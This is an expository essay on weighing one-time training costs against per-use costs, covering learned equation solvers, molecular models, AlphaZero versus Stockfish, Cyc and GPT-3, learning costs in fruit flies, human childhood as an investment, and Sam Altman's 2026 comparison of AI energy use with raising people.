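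If τ stays fixed, extra speed beyond about tenfold hardly matters, since 1/(1 − 1/S) is 1.11 at a speedup of 10 and 1.002 at 440. But a faster network is usually quicker to train as well, because training consists mostly of running it over the examples again and again. If training takes as long as E uses of the network per example, then τ = EM/S, and

N*/M = (γS + E) / (S − 1).

Huang and colleagues tested this on Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through porous ground. On a 64 × 64 grid, their network took 0.68 milliseconds per problem and a classical program of similar accuracy took 8.9 milliseconds, so S was 13. Solving 1,000 training examples took about nine seconds and training took about four minutes, or about 360 uses of the network per example. The network broke even after 31,000 problems. By the formula, a network that ran ten times faster with the same E would break even after about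 3,800.

The network compared less favorably with the classical program on finer grids. On a 512 × 512 grid, the same number of examples gave a break-even point of about 920,000 problems. The network had far more points to process, but its error depended mainly on how many examples it was trained on, so a classical program could still match it in a few milliseconds by using a coarse grid. With 500 examples or fewer, the network never broke even, because it took 9.5 milliseconds per problem and the classical program took 8.9. The network was slower even though it ran on a graphics processor and the classical program used a single core of an ordinary processor.

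A network can save little time on problems that classical programs already solve quickly. Huang and colleagues also retrained a published network on a heat-conduction problem that a classical program solves in 4.35 milliseconds. Training took nearly seven hours, the time needed for about 5.7 million classical solves. Counting only the pass through the network, it would make up for its training time after 16 million uses. But preparing each input raised the time per problem to 28 milliseconds, which is slower than the classical program, so in practice the network would never make up for its training time.

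Li, Kovachki and colleagues introduced one of the best-known learned solvers in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020). They wanted to infer the starting state of a swirling fluid from a few noisy measurements made later, which meant simulating the fluid 30,000 times from different guesses. Each simulation took their network 0.005 seconds, 440 times faster than the 2.2 seconds their classical program needed. The whole job took 2.5 minutes with the network, compared with over 18 hours with the classical program.

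But generating the data and training the network had taken 12 hours. Including that time, the network took about 12 hours against the classical program's 18, a gain of 1.5 times, with a break-even point near 20,000 simulations. Li and colleagues reported the 12 hours and pointed out that they could reuse the network for other measurements. A second job of the same size would take the classical program another 18 hours and the network another 2.5 minutes, raising the overall gain to about three times.

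### Choosing a fair rival

The 18-hour figure depends on the choice of classical program. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 76 papers available by April 2023 that claimed to beat a classical method on equations related to fluids. They judged that 60 of them, or 79 per cent, had used a weak classical method for comparison. Many had compared the speed of a less accurate network with that of the very accurate classical program that produced the training data, although that program would also run much faster on a coarser grid. Others had chosen a slow classical method when much faster ones existed.

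McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger classical programs, which won seven of them. One network had been 24 times faster than the original classical program but was 10 times slower than the stronger one. The Fourier neural operator was still faster, but by 7 times instead of 1,000, and it ran on a graphics processor while the classical program ran on a laptop's CPU.

If the network's sevenfold speed advantage held for the 30,000 simulations, which McGreivy and Hakim did not re-run, each classical simulation would take about 0.035 seconds and the whole job less than 18 minutes. The network would still need its 12 hours of preparation, so instead of saving a modest amount of time, it would take about forty times as long as the classical method. Its break-even point would rise from about 20,000 simulations to about 1.4 million.

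The ten repeats lean towards highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where classical methods work best, so the proportion of seven in ten may not hold elsewhere. McGreivy and Hakim also asked the papers' authors to point out mistakes. Fifteen replied, six of whom disagreed, and McGreivy and Hakim changed several entries in response. Anyone can run the code for the repeats, whereas the 79 per cent figure depends on expert judgment.

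McGreivy and Hakim recommended that researchers report how many times a learned program must be used to save as much computation as its data and training took. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *Breakeven complexity*. For a given budget, they estimated the best split between generating data and training. They then found the classical setting that matched the resulting network's error with the least computation, and timed both on the same type of hardware. On some simple periodic flows, networks needed hundreds of thousands of uses to break even. Some networks with low error also compared poorly once computation was counted.

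The number consistently fell as the problems became harder, for example when flows became more turbulent or simulations ran longer. This is consistent with the result on Darcy flow because the two experiments changed different things. More turbulence increases the computation a classical program needs to reach a given accuracy, but a finer grid doesn't if a coarse one is already accurate enough. The case for learned solvers is therefore strongest on problems that need the most computation, though training examples for those problems also take the most computation to produce.

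Even if training took no time or energy, the networks wouldn't be best in every case. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, ignored the one-time cost and compared networks with classical programs on Darcy flow, a flow that changes over time, and the air pressure on a vehicle. The networks took much less time when low to moderate accuracy was enough. At high accuracy the classical programs did better on all three problems, so using the tested networks more often would not have made them the better choice. Stuart had helped to develop the Fourier neural operator, which gives the result some extra weight.

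Huang and Stuart also counted arithmetic operations. On Darcy flow, the network's advantage came mostly from using operations that suit modern chips, not from needing notably fewer operations. On the vehicle, the network did less calculation because it predicted only the pressure on the surface, while the classical program had to calculate the air flow all around the vehicle.

### One molecule or many

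Learned simulators of molecules also raise the question of what counts as another use. A molecular dynamics program moves every atom in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, but a protein may take a microsecond or much longer to change shape, so simulating one change can take a billion steps. Researchers now train generative models on such simulations to produce the shapes, or the jumps between them, directly.

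Olsson, Noé and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Under the Streetlight*, complain that papers on these models routinely claim speedups of, say, 1,000 times without counting the simulations used for training or the training itself. For a model of a single molecule, they ask researchers to report the break-even number of questions against a stated reference method, counting data generation and training together as the one-time cost. Suppose that generating the data took 5,000 processor-hours, training took 1,000, and the model cuts the time per question from 100 processor-hours to 0.1. The model is 1,000 times faster per question and breaks even after about 60 questions. A laboratory with five questions would use about 6,000 processor-hours with the model, compared with 500 using the reference method.

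The choice of reference method matters as much here as it does for equations. Chemists seldom answer such questions by plain simulation, because they have methods that push a molecule over the barriers between its shapes. If one of these methods took 10 hours per question, the break-even number would rise from 60 to about 600. Olsson and colleagues say that papers rarely compare a model with even one such method. They don't name the papers at fault or estimate how common each fault is, so this is expert testimony, not a count like McGreivy and Hakim's. But several of them build these models themselves and have little reason to exaggerate.

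A transferable model takes a description of any molecule and should work on molecules that were not in its training data. Olsson and colleagues argue that a break-even number for each molecule is the wrong measure for such a model. They compare training it to setting the parameters of a force field, the table of forces that an ordinary simulation uses. Chemists have used force fields such as AMBER and CHARMM for decades, and nobody divides the cost of making them among the users, because nobody could have listed the users in advance.

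However, the number of uses is finite even if it is unknown, and the argument holds only if the model does transfer. Olsson and colleagues therefore want to divide the processor time spent on the data among the systems unlike the training data on which researchers have demonstrated accuracy. Suppose a transferable model took 600,000 processor-hours to produce and saves 99.9 hours per question. If tests have shown that it works on 20 unfamiliar proteins, each protein is assigned 30,000 hours, and the model breaks even after about 300 questions on each. If it works on 20,000, each is assigned 30 hours, and the model breaks even on the first question. The per-use speed is the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on how widely the model has been shown to generalise.

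### AlphaZero and Stockfish

The best-known contest between a learned program and a hand-built one was in chess. Volunteers have developed the chess program Stockfish since 2008, and until 2020 it judged positions by rules they had written and tuned. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million.

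AlphaZero was a thousand times more efficient than Stockfish in the number of positions it examined, but it ran each one through a large network. Both programs had 44 ordinary processor cores, and AlphaZero also had four of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to run the network. If a core draws about 10 watts, including its share of the server, and each TPU another 40, Stockfish's machine drew about 440 watts and AlphaZero's about 600. With equal thinking time, AlphaZero used more electricity and played better.

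Comparing the programs at equal strength is fairer. In matches with unequal clocks, Stockfish came out ahead only when it had about thirty times as long to think. At that ratio, Stockfish used about 1.3 kWh with three hours of thinking per game, and AlphaZero needed about 0.06 kWh to match it, or about a twentieth as much electricity.

Critics of DeepMind had made the same complaint about this contest that McGreivy and Hakim later made about equation solvers. In the first match, announced in 2017, Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move and little memory. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected that these settings were strange and made the result hard to interpret. The 2018 match used conditions close to those of computer chess tournaments, and AlphaZero still won.

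DeepMind trained AlphaZero for chess on 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours. At roughly 100 watts per TPU, including a share of the server, training used about 4,500 kWh. AlphaZero saves about 1.26 kWh per long game at equal strength, so it would take about 3,600 games to recover that electricity.

Stockfish also had a one-time cost. Since 2013 its volunteers have tested changes on Fishtest, a network of their own computers, by playing thousands of games between the old and new versions. One core running for a year uses about 88 kWh, so about 50 core-years of testing use as much energy as AlphaZero's chess training run. The volunteers had almost certainly used well over that by 2016, when they released the version that AlphaZero beat. The table assumes 300 core-years. Its last row also counts toward the chess total the 13-day run on 5,000 TPUs in which DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go.

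| What counts | Stockfish, in kWh | AlphaZero, in kWh | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing only, at equal strength | 1.3 a game | 0.06 a game | AlphaZero |
| Also AlphaZero's chess training | 1.3 a game | 4,500 + 0.06 a game | Stockfish, up to about 3,600 games |
| Also Stockfish's testing | 26,000 + 1.3 a game | 4,500 + 0.06 a game | AlphaZero, from the first game |
| Also AlphaZero's Go training | 26,000 + 1.3 a game | 160,000 + 0.06 a game | Stockfish, up to about 107,000 games |

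The leader changes from each row to the next. The wattages are rough, but doubling or halving any of them wouldn't change which program leads in each row. The missing data matter more. DeepMind has not published how much computing its trial runs took, and six trials the size of the final run would erase AlphaZero's lead in the third row. There is also no record of the hours that volunteers spent on Stockfish.

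The number of uses is just as uncertain. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so it has played hardly any games outside the company's tests. Stockfish runs on phones and chess websites, usually for a few seconds at a time and on positions where a weaker program would do. If the one-time costs are divided only among the games people wanted, Stockfish has a far lower cost per game in every row that includes training.

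Stockfish has since combined the two approaches. In 2020 its developers added a small network that judges positions and runs on ordinary processors, and in 2023 they removed the last hand-written rules for judging them, though the search is still hand-built. The early networks learned from positions that Stockfish itself had scored. Later ones learned largely from the games of Leela Chess Zero, a public project that copied AlphaZero's method. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern among equation solvers, where the best-supported mixed designs keep a classical program and train a network to correct one part of it.

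Developing today's Stockfish has therefore taken much more computing than developing the version AlphaZero beat. If 10,000 cores are testing changes at any one time, a modest guess for recent years, they use as much electricity every two days as AlphaZero's chess training did. Testing since 2013 has taken at least several thousand core-years. Five thousand would use about 440,000 kWh, as much as nearly a hundred such training runs. Each test is a small search for a better program, so the "hand-built" program has long been partly a product of machine search.

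### The programmers' years

Most of what goes into a hand-built program is people's work, which a count of electricity leaves out. An extreme example is Cyc, a project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements that a computer could reason with. His company was still working on it after he died in 2023. In a 2025 essay on the project's history, Yuxi Liu estimated that it had produced about 30 million statements and taken some 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

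To compare this labour with the training of a network, the next table converts labour into the same units as computing in four ways, for Cyc and the final training run of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The conversions are based on 2,000 working hours a year, a brain that uses 20 watts and does 10^15 FLOP a second, as Cotra assumed, and a body that uses 100 watts. Researchers at Google estimated GPT-3's electricity use in 2021, and the $5 million is a rough figure based on cloud prices at the time.

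| Unit | Cyc | GPT-3's final run | Higher one-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $200 million | about $5 million | Cyc, by 40 times |
| Computation | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Cyc, by nearly 50 times |
| Energy, brains at work only | 80,000 kWh | 1.3 million kWh | GPT-3, by 16 times |
| Energy, whole bodies all year | 1.8 million kWh | 1.3 million kWh | Cyc, slightly |

The rows differ because an hour of a person's work costs a lot in wages, uses little energy and, on Cotra's figure, involves a lot of computation. That figure is very uncertain. If a brain does only a hundredth as much computation, Cyc falls below GPT-3 in the second row as well. Counting in money makes the ranking depend on wages. If the people who wrote Cyc had been paid a tenth as much, it would look nearly ten times more efficient, even though they did the same work and the program could do the same things.

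GPT-3's column also omits labour. People wrote its training text, and by the earlier estimate just typing it took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP of brain activity, 14 times the total for building Cyc. If we count the authors' time for both systems, GPT-3 has the higher one-time cost in computation. The two systems also do different things, and nobody has published how many questions Cyc has answered, so we can't compare its average cost per use with GPT-3's.

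The number of uses is roughly known for XCON, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists). The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980 to check that customers' orders included all the necessary parts. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, and its estimated savings were $25 million a year. But the company kept releasing new products, and roughly half of XCON's several thousand rules changed each year. The programmers' work was therefore partly a recurring cost, like retraining a network.

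Classical equation solvers also took labour to build, which the law of Huang and colleagues sets to zero. An engineer choosing between a solver and a network today can ignore that labour because it is already done. It also cancels out of the break-even number if the network learned from the solver's output, since both then depend on the same past work. AlphaZero, however, learned from its own games, so counting the work of Stockfish's programmers raises Stockfish's total but not AlphaZero's.

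## Inborn and learned skill in animals

Animals, like chess programs, can have their skills built in or learn them. A spider can build a working web without practice, because natural selection shaped its nervous system over millions of years. A young chimpanzee takes years to learn to crack nuts with a stone. Both skills needed preparation, but the spider inherits the results of its ancestors' evolution, while each chimpanzee has to learn for itself and cannot pass the skill on genetically.

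### The cost of being able to learn

Biologists distinguish the cost of having a learning ability from the cost of using it. An animal bears a constitutive cost if having the ability leaves it worse off in other ways even when it learns nothing, for example because it must grow and feed extra brain tissue. It bears an operating cost if the act of learning leaves it worse off. The constitutive cost corresponds to F and the operating cost to v.

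Two biologists, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, looked for both costs in fruit flies. They first spent 51 generations breeding flies that learned well, as described in Mery and Kawecki (2002), *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*. In each generation the flies could lay eggs on an orange or a pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later the researchers put in fresh jellies without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs then laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered the bitter fruit therefore left more offspring. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for orange gave no lasting advantage.

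The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within two dozen generations all the selected flies learned well. Unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough training. Selection had mostly made the flies learn faster and remember longer.

To measure the constitutive cost, Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, made larvae compete for food. They put eggs in vials that already held eggs of a white-eyed strain, with too little food for all the larvae. *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki's review of these experiments, reports that unselected flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors and flies selected for learning about 55 per cent. So four unselected flies survived for every white-eyed one, but only about 1.2 selected flies did. The larvae did not have to remember a fruit in these vials. Crosses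 between the populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation.

Female flies bred for better learning had lives 15 per cent shorter than those of unselected females, and males had lives 10 per cent shorter. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent worse when young. Kawecki doubts that the shorter life matters much in nature, where few flies live long enough to age, and considers the weakness of the larvae far more important.

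### The cost of learning

In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) divided a sample from each of five selected and five unselected populations between two cages, with 50 males and 50 females in each cage, and counted the eggs they laid. In one cage the flies had to learn every day for 24 days. Quinine made the pineapple jelly bitter one day and the orange jelly bitter the next, so each lesson contradicted the last. The other cage had the same jellies and sparse food but never any quinine.

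The unselected flies, which hardly learned anything, laid as many eggs with the lessons as without. The selected flies did too at first, but from about the twelfth day those that had to learn fell progressively behind those that did not. Survival was about 70 per cent in all the groups.

The five selected populations varied considerably around that average. Only two showed a statistically significant decline, and one showed none. The populations that learned best had the largest drop in egg-laying, but this correlation is based on five data points. The cause is also uncertain. Storing and erasing memories may take energy that would otherwise go into eggs, or the flies may have become wary of both fruits and held back their eggs. Mery and Kawecki had no direct evidence that the flies had diverted energy.

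Results in other animals are mixed. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning with unselected wasps and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or egg numbers. The only sign of a cost was a slow decline in the wasps' learning once selection stopped. *The quick are the dead* cites selected worms that survived less well but sired more offspring, and guppies bred for large brains that had fewer young but survived better among predators. Selection does not always work, either. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, about ten generations of selecting flies in a maze brought no clear improvement. The fly experiments therefore show that both costs can exist, but not how large either would be in other species.

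Whether a cost is one-time or per-use also depends on whether we mean the ability to learn or a particular learned skill. When a fly learns that pineapple is bitter, the cost of the lesson is a per-use cost of its ability to learn, but a one-time cost of the skill of avoiding pineapple, which the fly can then use at every meal. An animal that learns therefore has to spread the cost of its brain over everything it learns, and the cost of each lesson over the occasions when the lesson helps.

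### When learning beats inborn behaviour

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens distinguished change between generations from change within an animal's life, which he argued biologists had confused when they said that learning suits changing environments. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his view that learning has its advantage where events differ between generations but are regular within one. An animal can inherit the right behaviour if nothing changes between generations, and what it learns is of no use the next day if everything changes daily.

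Suppose selection uses resources E to produce an inborn skill, which then serves M animals in each of G generations, with n uses per animal. Each use's share of those resources is E/(GMn). A learned skill that takes resources L to acquire serves only the animal that learned it, so each use's share is at least L/n, or L/m if the world changes after m uses. Change between generations raises the share for inborn skills by making G small, and change within a lifetime raises the share for learned skills by making m small.

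Learning also takes up part of a life. Let an animal live for time T, spend t of it learning, and afterwards choose correctly with probability w. An animal that relies on inborn behaviour chooses correctly with probability b from the start. The learner makes more correct choices when

(1 − t/T) × w > b.

Change within a lifetime lowers w, change between generations lowers b, and a short life raises t/T. This simplified condition assumes that the learner achieves nothing while learning.

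In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated the evolution of learning in a population of 1,000 animals. Each animal had a network of ten nodes that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as its colour. Natural selection could change all the network's connections, but learning could change only four. The animals lived for 500 steps and could not eat during the steps they spent learning. In the remaining steps, they chose among five food items, and those that ate best had the most offspring. The relation between cue and quality changed from time to time.

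When the environment shifted slightly once in a hundred generations, animals that could not learn chose almost as well as those that could, and they gathered more energy because they began eating at once. When it shifted greatly in every generation, the non-learners did no better than random choice, which yields about 41 per cent of the energy of the best item on offer, and the learners did much better. Which kind of animal gathered more energy therefore depended on how long inherited knowledge stayed accurate.

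Lifespan also affected learning. When the environment shifted every generation, the animals evolved to spend about 17 of their 500 steps learning, or 3.4 per cent. The same lessons would take up 34 per cent of a 50-step life. In simulations with the shorter life, learning evolved less often, and the animals that did learn took fewer lessons but spent a larger share of their lives on them. A follow-up, *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning*, again found that individual learning evolves when change is more frequent or larger. But Kozielska and Weissing kept the world constant within each lifetime, so their simulation tests only the half of Stephens's argument that concerns change between generations.

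Stephens and Aimee Dunlap tested both halves of the argument on live flies in an experiment published in 2009. They varied how often the best choice changed and how reliable the flies' experience was, and after 30 generations the flies' learning depended on both, much as the argument predicts. Their 2014 paper, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, showed that selection can also shape what an animal learns easily. Flies learned better from smells if smell had reliably warned their ancestors of bitterness, and better from colours if colour had. *Origins of Knowledge* describes a similar bias in rats. They readily connect a taste with sickness, and a light or sound with an electric shock, but not a taste with a shock, or a light or sound with sickness. Part of the preparation for a learned skill is therefore inborn, and it makes the skill easier to learn.

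### How learned skill becomes inborn

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution, an idea now known as the Baldwin effect. Animals do not pass on what they have learned, but those that can learn a useful behaviour survive to have offspring. Among these, the animals born closest to the right behaviour learn it soonest. Over generations the inborn part can grow until little is left to learn.

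Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple model of inborn and learned skill in 1987. Each simulated animal had 20 connections, and a gene could switch a connection on, switch it off or leave it to learning. Only one of the 2^20 combinations, about a million, was useful. Each animal had 1,000 attempts to guess the connections left to learning. In the first generation, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half left the connection to learning.

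With those proportions, about three animals in a thousand begin life with no wrong connection, and roughly one in six of those finds the answer within 1,000 guesses, so a population of 1,000 should produce a successful animal about every second generation. If chance had to set all 20 connections at birth, a successful animal would take about a thousand generations to appear. In the model, animals that found the answer early had more offspring, so the right inborn settings spread quickly. Some connections stayed undecided because an animal with only a few left to guess finds the right settings almost at once and gains little from inheriting them.

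Learning can also slow evolution. If an animal can learn to compensate for poor inborn behaviour, the genes behind that behaviour do it less harm, and selection removes them more slowly. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, found that learning could either speed up or slow down evolution. They bred some populations to lay their eggs on orange and others on pineapple, and gave half of each group a chance to learn from quinine which fruit to avoid. Among flies bred for pineapple, those that could learn evolved a stronger inborn preference for it than those that couldn't. Among flies bred for orange, the chance to learn reduced the change in inborn preference. An insecticide accident destroyed 14 of the 39 populations midway, so the later results are based on fewer populations.

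Kawecki offers a hypothesis to explain this. The flies began with a mild preference for orange, laying about 57 per cent of their eggs on it, against only 40 per cent on pineapple in the corresponding measurement. Learning might help a fly that strongly dislikes the right fruit very little, because it seldom tries it, and help a nearly neutral fly a great deal. Learning would then widen the gap between better and worse genes among flies that initially prefer the wrong fruit, and narrow it among those that already prefer the right one.

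The experiment also shows a limit to the argument that stable environments favour inborn behaviour. The right fruit never changed in these populations, yet the flies that had a chance to learn became better learners. Inborn behaviour is more efficient in a constant environment once selection has produced it, but until then the ability to learn is useful.

### What fits into a genome

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. Colts walk within hours of birth, and squirrels leap between trees within months. He argued that when animals do learn, they learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains.

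The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections, and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is roughly 10^11. A full list would need about 4 × 10^15 bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits, which is about 600,000 times too few. The nematode C. elegans has only 302 neurons and some 7,500 connections, so a full list takes about 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. Zador concluded that evolution has to compress the wiring of larger brains into short rules. He calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck.

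In 2024 Zador and his colleagues Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov tried such compression on artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a short label, then trained a much smaller network, representing the genome, to produce the strength of any connection from the labels of the two neurons it joined. The small network's description could be several orders of magnitude shorter than the full list of connections, and the large network rebuilt from it could perform nearly as well as the original before any training. On the harder problems, the compressed networks also learned new tasks better. This shows that short rules can encode a good deal of skill. But the original network gained its skill through ordinary training, not evolution, and nobody knows whether real genomes work in a comparable way.

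The same arithmetic can also suggest the opposite, that most of the wiring comes from learning because the genome is too small to describe it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in 2022 that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume starts with nothing useful in it and learns from scratch, directed by a small inborn part. The bottleneck calculation cannot settle this, since it rules out only a genome that lists every connection. In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger objects to the idea of a list altogether. He argues that genes start a process of growth, and that the wiring does not exist anywhere until the brain has grown.

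Every animal has to grow its own nervous system. A spider's genome is as easy to copy as a file of weights, so the cost of evolving an inborn skill is spread over all spiders. But a spider can't use the skill until it has built a nervous system from its copy of the genome, and the cost of building it is spread over that spider's life alone.

### Childhood as an investment

Building a human brain takes more food than building any other part of a child. Kawecki gives the usual figures: the adult brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight and uses about 20 per cent of the energy a person consumes at rest, and the infant's share can reach 50 per cent. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined existing brain scans to estimate the brain's use of glucose from birth to adulthood. They found that the brain's share of energy peaks at around four or five years, rather than at birth, when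 the brain is largest relative to the body. At the peak, the brain uses the equivalent of about 66 per cent of the body's energy use at rest and 43 per cent of the child's daily energy needs.

Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when the brain takes the most energy, and grow faster again as its share falls. They concluded that the growing brain competes with the growing body. The timing matches closely, but that can't establish that one causes the other.

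Human children depend on others for food for an unusually long time. In 2000, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues compiled figures on hunter-gatherers and wild chimpanzees. By the age of 15, chimpanzees have eaten 43 per cent of the food they can expect to eat in their lives and gathered 40 per cent of what they can expect to gather. Hunter-gatherers have eaten 22 per cent and produced only 4 per cent. They eat more than they produce until about the age of 20, and their surplus peaks at around 45.

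Kaplan and the economist Arthur Robson turned this into a theory in 2002. A large brain that takes decades to train is an investment with early costs and late returns, so it pays only for animals that live long. A longer life in turn makes it worth putting more into the brain, and the two evolved together. For a population of constant size, the condition is

Σ l(x) × [y(x) − c(x)] ≥ 0,

where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, y(x) is the food a person of that age produces, c(x) is the food they eat, and the sum runs over all ages. Childhood contributes a large negative amount. The adult surplus has to make up for it, and counts only as far as people live to produce it.

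About 35 per cent of chimpanzees reach the age of 15, and those that do can expect to live 15 more years. For hunter-gatherers the figures are about 60 per cent and 39 years. Econlib, an economics website, quotes Robson's conclusion that hunter-gatherers could not recoup what they invest in children if they died as early as chimpanzees. The site compares parents to firms, which hand out free samples only if they expect to stay in business long enough to earn back the loss.

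Suppose a child eats 1,800 kilocalories (kcal) a day for 18 years, or about 11.8 million kcal, and obtains a quarter of that food themselves. The shortfall is about 8.9 million kcal. An adult who produces an average of 1,000 kcal a day more than they eat would cover this shortfall in about 24 years, at age 42. Someone who died at 30, the chimpanzee's life expectancy, would have covered only half. Someone who lived to 54 would have another 12 years of surplus, which could help cover the shortfalls of children who died young.

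Anthropologists disagree over whether learning is the reason for humans' long childhood. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues proposed in 1998 that long life came first, because older women who could no longer have children helped their daughters' children survive by feeding them. On this account, long life leads to late adulthood, as it does in other mammals, and the years of learning are a by-product. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe tested the need for practice in 2002 among the Hadza of Tanzania. Hadza who had spent years away at boarding school dug tubers, climbed trees and shot arrows at targets about as well as those who had stayed. However, shooting at targets does not test the ability to track animals, which may take far more practice.

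A larger study by Jeremy Koster and colleagues in 2020 used about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. On average, hunters were most productive between 30 and 35 and stayed highly skilled for much of adulthood. This peak is earlier than the one in Kaplan's figures but still years after the body has matured, so the later improvement must come from something other than growth. The objections concern what caused the long childhood. They don't change the accounting, because somebody still has to produce the food that children eat, and grandmothers can do so only if they live long enough.

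### A specialist and a slow learner

Whether an inborn specialist or a slow learner ranks as more efficient depends on how we count the energy used in growing up. In an invented example, the task is to bring in a meal. The specialist hatches with a single method of finding food. It uses 50,000 kcal to grow and 500 kcal to find each meal. The learner uses 5 million kcal to grow and train, but only 100 kcal to find each meal. Both find two meals a day as adults.

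| What counts | Specialist, kcal per meal | Learner, kcal per meal | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of development, charged to one meal | 50,500 | 5,000,100 | Specialist |
| Development spread over 15 adult years | 505 | 557 | Specialist |
| Development spread over 39 adult years | 502 | 276 | Learner |
| Finding food only | 500 | 100 | Learner |

The learner breaks even with the specialist after (5,000,000 − 50,000)/(500 − 100) = 12,375 meals, or about 17 years. Over a single meal, the specialist looks about a hundred times more efficient, but if only the effort of finding food is counted, the learner looks five times more efficient. Over a lifetime, the learner is more efficient only if it lives past the break-even point, even though a longer life doesn't make it any better at finding food.

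Other changes can also reverse which animal uses less energy per meal. The table assumes that the specialist lives as long as the learner. If specialists last only a year, a new one has to grow every year, and their average rises to about 568 kcal a meal. The learner then uses slightly less, even with 15 adult years. If the food changes between generations so that the specialist's method works only half the time, the specialist's energy use doubles to about 1,000 kcal a meal, and the learner uses clearly less. But if the food changes within a lifetime, and the learner has to use a million kcal retraining every five years while the specialist's crude method still works, the learner's average over 39 years rises from 276 to about 522 kcal a meal, and the specialist uses less again.

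The learner also uses its brain for more than finding food. If half the energy spent on its upbringing went into learning to make tools, raise young and get on with others, only 2.5 million kcal count toward foraging. The average over 15 adult years then falls to 328 kcal a meal, well below the specialist's 505.

These figures exclude the evolutionary search that went into both animals. The specialist's 50,000 kcal seems low partly because natural selection had already produced its method. But selection also produced the learner's ability to learn, and nobody has measured which of the two took more search.

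## People compared with language models

In an interview in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared training language models with raising children. According to *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026), his interviewer, Anant Goenka of The Indian Express, had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query takes as much energy as charging several smartphones. Altman replied that critics unfairly compare the energy of training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He counted about 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time, as well as the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever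 lived.

Altman thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses. On that basis, he said, AI has probably already caught up. He gave no figures for people. Outlook Business reports that he also accepted concern about AI's total energy use as fair, because use is growing so fast.

He is right that comparing a model's one-time cost with a person's per-use cost is uninformative. But he offered two comparisons, which can lead to different conclusions. One compares the model's training with a person's upbringing, which are both one-time costs (F). The other compares the model answering a query with a person answering it, which are both per-use costs (v), and leaves out the training and the 20 years of food.

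### Objections to the sums and objections to the comparison

Some critics accepted the comparison but disputed how the energy was counted. In Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026), Mark Tyson asked whether AI's total should also include the energy used in human evolution and the Renaissance, since people invented computers. He has a point, because the comparison must count the energy used in evolution for both people and AI or for neither.

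Others rejected the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. Tyson mentions commentators who found it dehumanising to reduce childhood and learning to the energy they use. These critics deny that childhood is an input to producing a worker, so more accurate energy figures would not satisfy them.

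Their objection does affect the arithmetic, though, because most parents would feed their children just the same if the children never took a job. If childhood is worth having for its own sake, one could reasonably count all, some or none of the food eaten in childhood towards the adult's work. The calculations below count all of it, which is the rule least favourable to people.

### The energy in a person's food

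Someone who eats 2,000 kcal a day for 20 years takes in 14.6 million kcal, or about 17,000 kWh. Their brain uses about a fifth of this, or 3,500 kWh at 20 watts.

Suppose this person then works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, or 80,000 hours. The food eaten in childhood, spread over those hours, comes to 0.21 kWh per working hour. Food eaten during the career adds 0.42 kWh per working hour, counting meals on evenings, weekends and holidays. The total is about 0.64 kWh per working hour, a third of it from childhood.

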